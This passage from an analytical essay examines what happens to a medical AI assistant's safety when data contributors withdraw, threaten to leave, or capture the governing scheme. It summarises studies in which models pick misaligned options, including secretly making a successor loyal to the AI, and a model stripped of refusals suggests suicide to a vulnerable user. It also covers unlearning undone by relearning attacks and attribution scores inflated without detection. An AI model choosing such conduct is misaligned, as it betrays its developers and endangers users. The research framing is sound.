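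The Taiwanese case is good evidence that ordinary people can quickly deal with a difficult question about AI. But the case was unusually favourable, because hardly anyone except the fraudsters wanted the advertisements to stay. People would find it harder to agree on how frankly an assistant should discuss overdoses. Looking for common ground is also especially risky in medicine, where the answer both sides find reasonable may be a compromise between a true claim and a false one. The hospital and the forum might both accept "ask your doctor if you take ibuprofen often", which would not protect a patient with failing kidneys who takes it only occasionally.

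Tang's proposals also rely on developers, who would have to publish specifications of how their models should behave, show which clause guided an answer, and let outsiders check whether the models comply. In Taiwan, the citizens' ideas took effect because parliament made them law and the government could enforce that law against the platforms. Contributors who agreed on how a medical assistant should behave would likewise depend on whoever trains it.

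## What happens when contributors withdraw safety-relevant data

An agreement among contributors can break down when one of them leaves. Suppose the hospital, the publisher and the forum agree on how the medical assistant should answer questions about painkillers, and the developer trains it accordingly. A year later, the hospital removes its data over a fee dispute with the developer. The third premise of the substitution claim is that the assistant will remain safe anyway.

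The harm the hospital does by leaving depends on which data it withdraws. Some safety-relevant data are examples of good conduct, such as a conversation in which a pharmacist refuses to help someone hide a sedative in food. Others describe harm, such as abusive posts or case reports of poisoning, and a model can learn from them to recognise what it should avoid. Reliable sources, such as the hospital's protocols, help keep the model factually accurate. However, a model is usually safer without hazardous data, such as methods for making a virus more infectious. Researchers have studied the loss of each kind of data, though mostly by filtering it out themselves rather than by observing real contributors withdraw.

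### Reliable sources on the open web

The exception is the web, where site owners have been withdrawing pages from AI developers for several years. Owners can ask a crawler to stay out by naming it in a text file called robots.txt, which compliant crawlers check before collecting anything. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, using credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among the sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Differences in popularity don't fully explain this gap. The reputable share had been 23% in September 2023.

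Suppose a pool of training data has 100 documents from reputable sites and 100 from misinformation sites. If 60% of the reputable documents and about 9% of the misinformation documents were withdrawn, 40 and about 91 would remain, and the reputable share would fall from 50% to about 31%.

That figure overstates the effect. The 60.0% includes every site that bars any AI crawler, and no developer runs all of those crawlers. In May 2025, 52.5% of reputable sites and 4.8% of misinformation sites barred OpenAI's GPTBot, which would leave an evenly split pool 33% reputable. The rates for Anthropic's ClaudeBot would leave it 37% reputable. Real pools may not start evenly split. The study's own lists contain about five working reputable sites for every working misinformation site, and dropping all those that bar a crawler would lower the reputable share from 83% to 69%. About a quarter of the sites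 in each group also refused requests that carried ClaudeBot's name, so the gap in actual access is probably smaller than the gap in stated rules. Developers can also keep pages they collected earlier, buy licences and filter out poor sources. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not check whether crawlers obey the rules and could not see any company's training data.

The withdrawals may matter more when an assistant looks something up. By May 2025, 45% of the reputable sites also barred ChatGPT-User, the robot that fetches pages for ChatGPT users, while fewer than 5% of misinformation sites barred any single robot. An assistant that obeys these rules can still consult nearly all the misinformation sites but only about half the reputable ones. According to *terms.txt* (2026), more than a third of classified crawler requests come from robots that serve several purposes, so an owner who wants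 only to stop training may also remove their site from search without meaning to.

Large sources of text have also restricted access more often than small ones. Auditors of three training collections found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, but on 3.4% of domains picked at random. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), which cites the audit, examines how platforms set many of these rules for their customers.

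Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what such withdrawals do to a model. They took FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and removed every page from sites that barred any of the main AI crawlers in January 2025. This cut the collection by 8%. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version, full and reduced, and called the difference in performance the data compliance gap.

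The gap in general knowledge was close to zero. The reduced model averaged 42.8 across ten standard tests, and the full model averaged 42.5. The reduced model's lead comes from a single test, so it is not evidence that opt-outs help. Also removing 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, lowered the average only to 42.6. One reason the effect was so small is that other sites republish the news. Before the opt-outs, 0.354% of documents in the collection shared a run of 50 words with a New York Times article, and afterwards 0.267% did.

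Two losses bear more directly on safety. The reduced model was worse at resisting false claims that people had designed to fool language models. Fan and colleagues think exposure to newspaper articles can help with this. The reduced model also lost some medical knowledge. The team took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the medical sites that had opted out. Including those sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. In a shorter run, the first test showed no gain. These are modest effects in small models, but they suggest that a specialised field has fewer alternative sources than the news does. If the hospital withdraws its data, there may be no other source to replace its protocol for a rare kidney disorder in the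 medical assistant's training.

### Descriptions of harm

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that removing an abusive forum's data could make a model harder to detoxify, even though losing that data may seem harmless.

Their explanation starts from the way a model represents concepts. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal activations, and a developer can make the model politer by pushing its activations away from that direction as it writes, a technique called steering. But a model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. The paper defines the entanglement of concept i as

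entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a concept's direction, with length 1. Suppose the directions for toxicity and for blunt talk about the body have an overlap of 0.8. Pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity then also pushes it 8 units away from blunt talk about the body, which a medical assistant needs. In a toy model, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled than others, and became less so as the researchers added examples of them.

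To test this on language, the team trained billion-parameter models on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity. The table gives scores on one test, from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
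| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on demonstrations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The model trained on 4chan data was initially more toxic than the clean model, but less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering helped it more than strong steering helped the clean model, which scored 19.8, and did less damage to its general ability to predict text. With steering, the benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan data and then shrank. Toxicity is only one kind of harm, and these models are very small by current standards, so the best proportion for a large model could be quite different.

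The first row of the table matters most for the substitution claim. The abusive text helped only because somebody later trained or steered the model to behave better, which is value alignment. Without that work, withdrawing the forum's data makes the model less toxic. So contributors can't tell whether leaving would help or harm unless they know what the developer plans to do next.

### Examples of good conduct

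Text about how AI systems behave also influences how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens or slightly more. One learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the team filtered out most discussion of AI, along with stories about sinister machines such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

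The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios, each with one acceptable and one misaligned option. In one scenario, the assistant can make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
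|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus good conduct | 9% | 6% |

Picking at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model had hardly any leaning towards good conduct. The good examples produced a strong leaning, which also appeared on questions that the documents didn't cover. Much of the difference remained after post-training. When both models had the same post-training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples.

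The model would be much worse if everyone who supplied the good examples withdrew them before training, and somewhat better if novelists and AI critics withdrew their stories of machines that turn on their makers. This evidence comes from multiple-choice answers by models too weak to carry out any of the plans described. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the runs to measure how much the results vary, but a gap of 36 points is hard to attribute to chance.

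Refusals are a narrower kind of good example. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose post-training data contained no safety-related questions or refusals, and which had then learned to answer every request. The model did not become generally malicious, but it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. That rate is low, but a medical assistant that sometimes suggests suicide is hardly acceptable. A model that answers every request will also explain how to secretly sedate a relative.

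The effects can be wider when a developer removes refusals from a finished model. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B, an open model, to stop refusing prompts in a category they called safety, using 637 or fewer prompts that it had refused. Refusals in that category fell from 94% to about 37%. But refusals also fell in untargeted categories, from 67% to 10% for prompts about cybersecurity, from 96.5% to 39.5% for religious bias, and from 46% to 17% for medical and legal matters. When the team added examples of refusals in the other categories, refusals recovered fully for cybersecurity but only to 26% for medical and legal matters. A similar experiment that targeted cybersecurity reduced refusals less in other categories, and mostly affected the safety category.

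This method pushes a model away from refusing, so it is harsher than leaving some examples out of the original training. It more closely resembles a contributor demanding the removal of its refusals from an assistant already in use. A separate module would help limit the damage, but it wouldn't preserve the behaviour. Morrison and colleagues measured a safety score of 94.0 for BAR with its safety module and 74.9 before they added it.

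### Hazardous data

There is unusually strong evidence that withdrawal can also make a model safer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text about biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. On the harder of two tests of dangerous knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

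Filtering also held up longer than the safeguards that developers add after pretraining, which usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about the dangerous topics. Training on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the standard safeguards.

The filtering result suggests that data choices can help make models safer, but one contributor acting alone would achieve much less. The filter worked because it covered every source at once. If a single virology journal withdrew its papers, the same methods would remain in other journals, textbooks and reviews. Contributor control would match the filter only if nearly everyone with such text withdrew it, and even one contributor who stayed would determine how much the model knew.

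The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was given to them. When shown the abstract of a relevant paper, they answered questions about it well. An assistant that looks things up therefore needs protection at the time of use, which contributor control could help provide. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep dual-use knowledge in a database and open it only to trusted users. A virology institute that ran such a database on its own server could decide for itself whether to allow each query.

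Filtering works very well for biology but seems to backfire for toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because biology filtering targets knowledge, while toxicity filtering targets a propensity. A laboratory method is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never reads them can't reconstruct it, whereas rudeness takes no special knowledge and a model can pick it up anywhere. If they are right, contributors can withhold facts from a model quite effectively, but can't make it well behaved by withholding examples of bad behaviour.

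### Taking data out of a finished model

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the data before training began. The hospital in the example leaves a year after the assistant goes into service, which is much harder to deal with. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) describes opting out at that stage as ineffective.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains why withdrawn data is hard to remove from a trained model. A hospital can delete a patient's record from a database because it sits in one row, but nobody can find the model parameters that hold that record and no others. The sure way to remove the record's influence is to train a new model without it, which is expensive, and thousands of people might request it. A developer could collect requests and retrain once, but the old model would stay in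 use in the meantime.

Even retraining removes only the withdrawn data, not other data that resemble them. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw him because he appeared in some of the licensed holiday photographs. Similarly, an assistant retrained without the hospital's protocols might give much the same advice, which would be safer for the hospital's former patients even if the hospital objected.

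A less demanding approach is to prepare for withdrawals by arranging training so that each source affects only part of the system. FlexOlmo's separate modules isolate each source's effect on knowledge well, but BAR's shared layers, which average what several modules learned, are less effective at isolating effects on conduct. Developers can't apply this arrangement to models that are already trained.

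The remaining option is machine unlearning in the usual sense, which means adjusting a finished model until it behaves as though it had never seen the data. In a common test of these methods, researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it briefly on some of them, and then check whether it can recall the rest. If it can, the unlearning had suppressed those facts without removing them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites evaluations in which leading methods allowed recovery rates above 88%, and work showing that even harmless training on an unrelated task can undo the unlearning.

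Some methods seem to pass this test only because they damage the model's general ability. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied it to versions of an 8-billion-parameter model that had supposedly unlearned hazardous biology and computer security. With two methods that left the model otherwise intact, it regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. The versions that regained little had lost much of their general ability, which left them less able to relearn. A newer method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning better than several older ones, but still fell short of retraining without the data. *PrivUn* (2026) adds that standard benchmarks test only a model's answers to questions, not what someone could recover through further training.

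A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and block certain outputs with a filter. But a filter has to recognise what it blocks. To stop the assistant from repeating the hospital's dosing table, the developer would probably have to keep a copy of the table or train the filter on it, and either would be hard to reconcile with a request to delete the data.

Incomplete unlearning therefore weakens contributors' control over their data, but its effect on safety depends on what the model retains. If the hospital's warnings survive an attempt to remove them, the hospital loses control but the warnings still protect the kidney patient. If a virology institute's methods survive, the institute loses control and safety suffers too. Removing data too crudely could also damage the model's other behaviour, as the experiment with Mistral-7B showed.

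### Leaving, and threatening to leave

Nobody in these experiments had anything to gain by withdrawing data, but real contributors often do. They bear the burden of supplying safety data, while everyone who relies on the assistant benefits.

Suppose ten hospitals each hold a set of overdose cases. A hospital that supplies its set loses 3 units in staff time and legal risk, and makes the assistant safer by an amount worth 1 unit to each of the ten. If all ten supply their sets, each ends up with 10 − 3 = 7. A hospital that withdraws while the others stay gets 9, because it saves 3 and loses only 1. Each hospital does better by withdrawing, however many others have withdrawn, but if they all do, they all get nothing. Economists call this a public goods problem. It arises whenever a contribution is worth less to the contributor than what they give up to make it, but worth more than that to the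 group as a whole.

People often behave better than this model predicts. Volunteers write encyclopaedia articles without pay, and a hospital whose own patients use the assistant has good reasons to keep it safe. But contributors can harm users without meaning to. A newspaper that bars AI crawlers is usually protecting its income, and it has no reason to consider the effect on a stranger who later gets a worse answer.

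A contributor can also profit from the danger by threatening to leave. Suppose the hospital's overdose protocols cost £50,000 a year to maintain, and without them the developer would expect £5 million in compensation claims. The hospital could demand up to £5 million to stay, or it might ask that the assistant recommend its own clinic. Scarce data always bring bargaining power, but when the data prevent injuries, the bargaining puts patients at risk. If the developer wrongly assumes the hospital is bluffing, patients suffer before anyone retrains the model.

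Withdrawing data, or threatening to, can also serve good purposes. In July 2024, 26 of the news sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tracked changed their rules for a crawler run by the AI search company Perplexity from partial access to no access, a month after reports that the crawler had been ignoring robots.txt files. The patient forum might threaten to withdraw its data unless the assistant stops talking down to people with chronic illness. A rule that allowed this threat and forbade the hospital's would require someone to judge which demands are legitimate.

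There is also a conflict with the first premise, which requires each contributor to have a real effect on the assistant's behaviour. The larger that effect, the more damage the contributor can threaten to do. If withdrawing its data would change nothing, the hospital has no credible threat, but it also has no control over the assistant's behaviour.

### What could be done about it

The mildest remedy is a notice period. The hospital could agree to give six months' warning, during which the developer would look for other protocols and retrain. Ordinary contract law can enforce this without giving anyone new authority over the assistant's values. Data protection law already allows some delay. Bogen and colleagues note that California gives businesses 45 business days to answer a deletion request, which they can extend to 90. Six months would be too long for patients who withdraw consent to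 the use of their own records, so the scheme would have to separate personal records from protocols.

A notice period helps only if replacement data exists and someone checks that it is good enough. When the six months end, someone will have to decide whether the assistant should keep answering questions about overdoses. The developer could switch off that subject until it finds a new source. This would protect patients from bad advice, but it would also let the hospital shut down part of the service by leaving, which would strengthen its threat to leave.

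Having several suppliers of the same data gives further protection. If three hospitals supply overdose protocols, none of them can force concessions by threatening to withdraw, and each can still refuse to let its own records support an answer. Experiments by Fan and colleagues suggest that the web already provides this protection for news. It is less reliable for specialised medicine, and it fails when the suppliers leave together. The share of reputable news sites with a ban rose from 23% to 50% within four months, presumably because the sites had heard the same news about AI companies and had similar interests to protect.

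More suppliers can even make a shortage more likely. Suppose one set of protocols is enough, it costs c to supply, and its existence is worth b to each of n hospitals, where b is larger than c. Every hospital would like another to do the work. If they choose independently and none has a special reason to go first, each will be indifferent between supplying and waiting when the chance that all the others wait is c ÷ b. This gives

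probability that nobody supplies it = (c ÷ b)^(n ÷ (n − 1))

When c is 30% of b, the job goes undone 9% of the time with two hospitals and 26% of the time with ten. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. The hospitals could avoid it by agreeing to take turns, or someone could pay one of them to be the reserve. The payer would then choose whose protocols count as an adequate reserve, which would give it some authority over the assistant's behaviour, though perhaps not much.

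If contributors withdrew every example of good conduct, a developer could replace the examples fairly cheaply without finding another contributor. Tice and colleagues used AI models to write their documents, which totaled about 11 billion tokens. Adding such documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the models made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time with the late addition and 13.2% with documents added throughout. However, a developer who replaced the examples this way would decide what they showed, and so would regain the control over the assistant's conduct that the scheme was supposed to take away.

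The most dependable remedy is a core of safety data that nobody can withdraw. It need not be large, and might contain refusals, warnings about dangerous drugs, and examples of how to respond to someone in distress. Contributors to the core would give their data permanently, for payment or as a public service, and the developer would train every version of the assistant on it. Contributors would keep control of all other data. European data protection law offers some precedent, since it makes exceptions to the right to erasure where keeping the data serves the public interest. The core would end the hospital's power to threaten patients' lives, at least for the dangers it covered.

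The core would also need an owner to choose between the hospital's cautious refusals and the forum's frank answers, decide whether a warning is essential or merely useful, revise the core when medical advice changes, and reject contributors' requests to withdraw their examples. The owner could be the developer, a regulator, or a committee that the contributors elect. An elected committee might well do this better than a company, but it would still be a central authority that decides how the model must behave and trains it to behave that way.

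## Who can capture control that is meant for contributors

An elected committee in charge of the medical assistant's core safety data would be worth taking over. A drug firm that won most of the seats could soften the warnings about its own painkiller. A developer that won them would regain the power the scheme was meant to take from it. The fourth premise of the substitution claim is that nobody will capture the scheme, through its committee or otherwise.

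Capture means that a small group gains effective control over a scheme meant to serve many people. It can resemble delegation, in which members let someone decide for them. If the forum's 5,000 members appoint a mediator to negotiate with the developer, one person acts for thousands, but they chose her. Capture can also resemble ordinary inequality of influence. A kidney specialist's notes may shape far more answers than a forum member's posts, and most members would want the notes to have more influence.

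Capture differs from both because the members either never agreed to the power or can no longer take it back without losing a great deal. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity, says people who delegate digital permissions need to be able to hand over only part of a permission, revoke it later, and name someone responsible for each delegation. A mediator would meet these requirements if she could negotiate fees but not sell the posts, and if the members could dismiss her. If she then rewrote the rules so that nobody could dismiss her, she would have captured the scheme, even though her title and duties stayed the same.

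### Defaults

Most people never change a setting, so whoever chooses the default largely decides for them. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Marcin Lawenda measured this for AI training. In October 2026, Lawenda's software checked 3,445,751 working websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany for signals that refuse AI training. The share of sites with one ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

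Lawenda then compared the files containing these signals with the templates that platforms and hosting companies use. Company defaults had set between 15% and 78% of the refusals, depending on the country. One e-commerce platform, Shoptet, accounts for the Czech figure of 78%. In archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops, a line refusing AI training appeared on 23 between August and September 2026, which suggests that Shoptet added it in a single update. Without Shoptet's template, only 0.84% of Czech sites would refuse.

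Lawenda calls this delegated consent, a signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users. Settings that are on by default reach 60% to 95% of a company's sites, while settings that owners must switch on reach at most 2.1%. The companies have different customers, so the default may not explain the whole gap, but it probably explains most of it.

The 78% figure is probably too high for the Czech web as a whole. Lawenda's lists came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, so they left out many sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of all Slovak domains, 30% of the refusals came from defaults, compared with 71% on the Slovak list.

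Shoptet's default protects small shopkeepers who would never have found the setting, and any of them can change it. A default is not capture in itself, but Shoptet could reverse this one in its next update, perhaps because a developer paid it to, and few shopkeepers would notice.

Twitch, Amazon's streaming platform, chose the opposite default. Hawkins (2026), in *New Twitch Controversy Proves One Big Thing About AI*, reports that Twitch uses streamers' content to train Amazon's AI models unless they opt out, and that it didn't email them about the change. Twitch's chief product officer, Mike Minton, said, "If it was opt-in, nobody would opt-in." He was in effect admitting that the default gives Twitch permission that streamers would not have given.

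Lawenda describes three ways a platform can design the setting: refuse by default and tell its customers so, ask each customer at sign-up, or set nothing. Refusing by default protects the most sites, asking gives the best evidence of a real choice, and setting nothing leaves the decision to site owners, most of whom never make it.

For the patient forum, it seems best to ask members at sign-up and bar the operator from changing anyone's answer without asking again. That rule matters more than the choice of default, because it stops the operator from changing thousands of people's answers at once. This arrangement won't work as well for ABC, because somebody will have to turn each member's answer into rules for thousands of different predictions. A hospital can employ someone to write detailed policies, but most forum members will answer one question at most.

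### Platforms that hold other people's data

A platform can also sell what its users wrote. 404 Media's *Reddit: 'We Are in the Early Stages of Monetizing Our User Base'* describes Reddit's filing for its 2024 IPO. When it filed, Reddit had already signed data licences worth at least $203 million over two to three years, and Google was reportedly paying $60 million a year to train its models on Reddit posts.

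Reddit's users had tried to resist the company's plans for their data. According to the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, they blacked out or closed many of its forums, and Reddit took over several of them and signed deals with Google and OpenAI. (The largest blackout, in 2023, was mainly about access fees that threatened independent apps, although Reddit also wanted AI companies to pay.)

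Investors push Reddit towards such deals. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reports that Reddit's shares fell by a record 21% after it announced quarterly results without a new data licence, even though sales had risen by 61%. A buyer can also have ties to the seller. Robison (2024) reported in a February Fortune newsletter that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, owned 8.7% of Reddit. That doesn't show that OpenAI's later deal with Reddit was improper, but the patient forum's members would be unlikely to choose a mediator partly owned by the buyer's chief executive.

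Reddit is also tightening its control over its users' posts. According to MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026), the company will close its old public channel for collecting data in March 2027 but keep its existing agreements. Users who dislike scraping may welcome this, but it also makes the permission that Reddit sells more valuable.

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, made a similar deal with OpenAI. According to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*, some users replaced their answers with protest messages. One said moderators restored the answers within an hour and suspended the account for seven days. Under the site's terms, users cannot revoke permission to use what they post.

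Those terms are defensible because an author who deletes an answer also removes other people's edits and comments, and thousands of programmers may rely on that answer. However, Stack Overflow could keep answers on its site without licensing them for AI training. ABC would treat hosting and AI training as separate permissions, which is an advantage over most platforms' terms.

A platform's promises may also lapse if the platform fails. Character.AI, which runs chatbots that many people use as companions, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company's models, training data and users' private conversations were all on offer for sale or licence. According to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026),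 there are more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million that belong to people registered as minors.

Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026) reports that Character.AI wants to sell its app and data for $32 million to a firm that was set up the day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. Attorneys general from 42 jurisdictions object, and California's Rob Bonta argues that Character.AI had promised users it wouldn't sell their data. The company has since excluded data from minors' accounts from the sale. A Delaware court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 December. If the patient forum went bankrupt, a stranger could likewise buy its members' medical histories and the power to license them.

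Contributors do sometimes win. The ODI notes that the art site DeviantArt dropped its plan to use artists' work for training by default. Meta planned new terms that would have let it train AI on the websites of businesses with accounts on its platforms. *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause* (Cole, 2026) describes how Meta delayed the terms, then removed the word "train", and then put them on hold in November 2026. By then, a Norwegian court had suspended the terms in a case that 180 media companies supported, and the British competition authority had said it would investigate. The protesters at Stack Overflow had no support from an organisation or a court.

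One remedy is competition between intermediaries. If a forum's owner acts against its members' interests, they could move to another forum. This works only if they can take their posts with them and remove the old copies, which Stack Overflow's terms prevent. Developers might also buy from whichever intermediary scrutinized them least.

A fiduciary duty would address the problem more directly. It is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest and avoid conflicts with one's own. Houser and Bagby (2023), in *The Data Trust Solution to Data Sharing Problems*, argue for data trusts, in which a trustee would manage data for the people it concerns. A trustee who owed this duty to the forum's members couldn't license their posts merely to please investors. A trust might also have protected Character.AI's users, because a bankrupt trustee's creditors generally can't seize property held in trust.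 However, lawyers disagree about whether data count as property.

Other designs put members in charge. Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes a cooperative intermediary that pools its members' data and grants access according to their priorities. In 2020, RadicalxChange, a foundation that promotes data dignity, outlined a law to create and oversee data coalitions. Governments have moved slowly. The ODI notes that amendments to a British bill would have let "data communities" exercise people's data rights for them, but the bill lapsed at the 2024 election. The European Union's Data Governance Act provides for "data altruism organisations", which let people share data voluntarily for the benefit of society.

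All of these remedies need courts or regulators. This is consistent with the substitution claim, which rules out work on the model's values but allows work on the institutions around it.

### Votes and ratings

Even with an honest intermediary, contributors may gain by misreporting what they want. Suppose five people rank the assistant's possible answers to the question about painkillers. Three of them put a referral first, a warning second and a full explanation third. The other two put the warning first, the referral second and the explanation third. Each answer gets two points for every first place and one for every second place, so the referral wins. The two who prefer the warning can make it win instead by falsely ranking the referral last.

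| | Points if all are honest | Points if two raters lie |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | 8 | 6 |
| Warning | 7 | 7 |
| Explanation | 0 | 2 |

A voting rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever do better by lying. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule accepts every possible set of rankings and three or more outcomes can win, it is strategyproof only if one fixed voter always chooses the winner. A simple majority vote between two outcomes is strategyproof, but an assistant can usually answer a question in many more than two ways.

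The theorem also applies to AI training. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that one strategic rater can make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad, even if everyone else is honest. They also proved that preventing this manipulation can be as harmful as the manipulation itself. With *k* raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the average benefit that the best possible behaviour would provide, so with ten hospitals the guarantee is at most a tenth.

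These are worst cases. A nurse who rates a few dozen answers and doesn't know how others will vote would struggle to gain anything by lying. A drug firm that employed fifty raters and tracked the results could gain much more.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a partial remedy based on the median. Suppose five raters want the assistant's caution set at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a scale of 0 to 10. The average is 5. If the rater who wants 7 claims to want 10, the average rises to 5.6, but the median stays at 5. Their method estimates what each rater wants and takes the median for every feature of an answer. For this to work, the developer must be able to adjust each feature separately, and each rater must have judged a wide enough range of answers. Under these conditions, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so four times as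 many comparisons halve it.

The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how strongly people feel, but this can hurt a minority. In the earlier example of 100 raters, 19 have kidney disease and badly need a warning about ibuprofen, while the other 81 slightly prefer a shorter answer. The median result is the shorter answer. A scheme that gave the 19 more weight because they care more would have to rely on people's own reports of how much they care, which gives everyone a reason to exaggerate.

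No such rule helps if one person casts most of the votes. If 500 of the forum's 5,000 members take part in a ballot, someone with 501 fake accounts can outvote them. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Language models have made it easier because they can write a convincing medical history for every invented patient.

Identity checks would stop most of this. Hospitals are easy to check because they already appear on official registers, but many patients would leave a forum that asked for their passports. An outside organisation could confirm that each member is a different real person without telling the forum who they are. But it could then decide who gets a vote, so members would need a way to appeal its decisions or replace it.

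Another defence is to weight votes by something hard to fake, such as money or data. The best evidence on how this works comes from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups that manage shared software or funds by voting with digital tokens. Members can usually buy tokens and can often delegate their votes to a representative.

*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) studied 54 such projects, 52 of which had data on delegates. In the typical project, the largest delegate held about 42% of the delegated voting power and the ten largest held about 98%. In about two thirds of the projects where the researchers could assess the quorum (the minimum vote needed for a valid decision), the largest delegate could meet it alone.

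*Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) finds that token ownership is just as unequal. In four major projects, the Gini coefficient was above 0.99, on a scale where 0 means everyone holds the same amount and 1 means one person holds everything. Accounts that hold almost nothing push this figure up, so the shares held by the largest delegates are more informative.

Madhwal and colleagues caution that concentration does not prove capture. A delegate with 42% of the votes may have earned them by doing the job well, and the people who delegated those votes can often take them back. Meeting a quorum also doesn't guarantee winning the vote. But the voting rules would offer members little protection if such a delegate turned against them.

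Pahari (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, finds that token registration, staking (locking tokens up) and delegation all help to concentrate voting power, although they were meant to improve security or participation. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) notes that intermediaries such as the trading platforms Binance and Coinbase also hold large amounts of voting tokens. The platforms have never voted with these tokens, but technically they could.

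Whoever writes the ballot may also have some power over the result. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) reports that the share of voting power an option receives is associated with whether the author chose it, what stance it takes and where it appears on the ballot. This doesn't prove that the author or the ballot's layout changes votes, since authors may choose options that most voters already like.

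Votes based on contributed data would be harder to buy than votes based on tokens, because the drug firm can buy tokens in an afternoon but can't so easily buy ten years of hospital records. Even so, weighting votes by data would favour whoever has the most, and a publisher with a million pages would outvote every patient on the forum. Designers can give each member one vote, which rewards creating fake members, or weight votes by assets, which rewards large owners. They could also require a majority under both rules, much as some federations require a majority of citizens and of states. This would make capture harder, but it would also make it easier for either side to block a necessary change.

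### Inflated scores and planted behaviour

Some schemes would pay contributors, or give them votes, according to how much their data improve the model, which gives contributors a reason to manipulate the measurement. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, studied a system in which participants train on their own data and send a central server only the resulting changes to the model. The server combines the changes and scores how much each participant has helped. One dishonest participant could greatly increase its score without making the model less accurate or setting off the checks the researchers used to detect unusual changes, and most honest participants' shares of the credit fell.

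Suppose ten hospitals split £1 million a year according to such scores, and each deserves £100,000. If one cheats and raises its share to 25%, the other nine get about £83,000 each. If the scores also set votes, the cheating hospital gets a quarter of those too. The other hospitals would have little reason to suspect anything, because the assistant would work as well as before. The method that Gao and colleagues tested relies on a model that sorts things into categories, so the result may not apply to language models that write free text.

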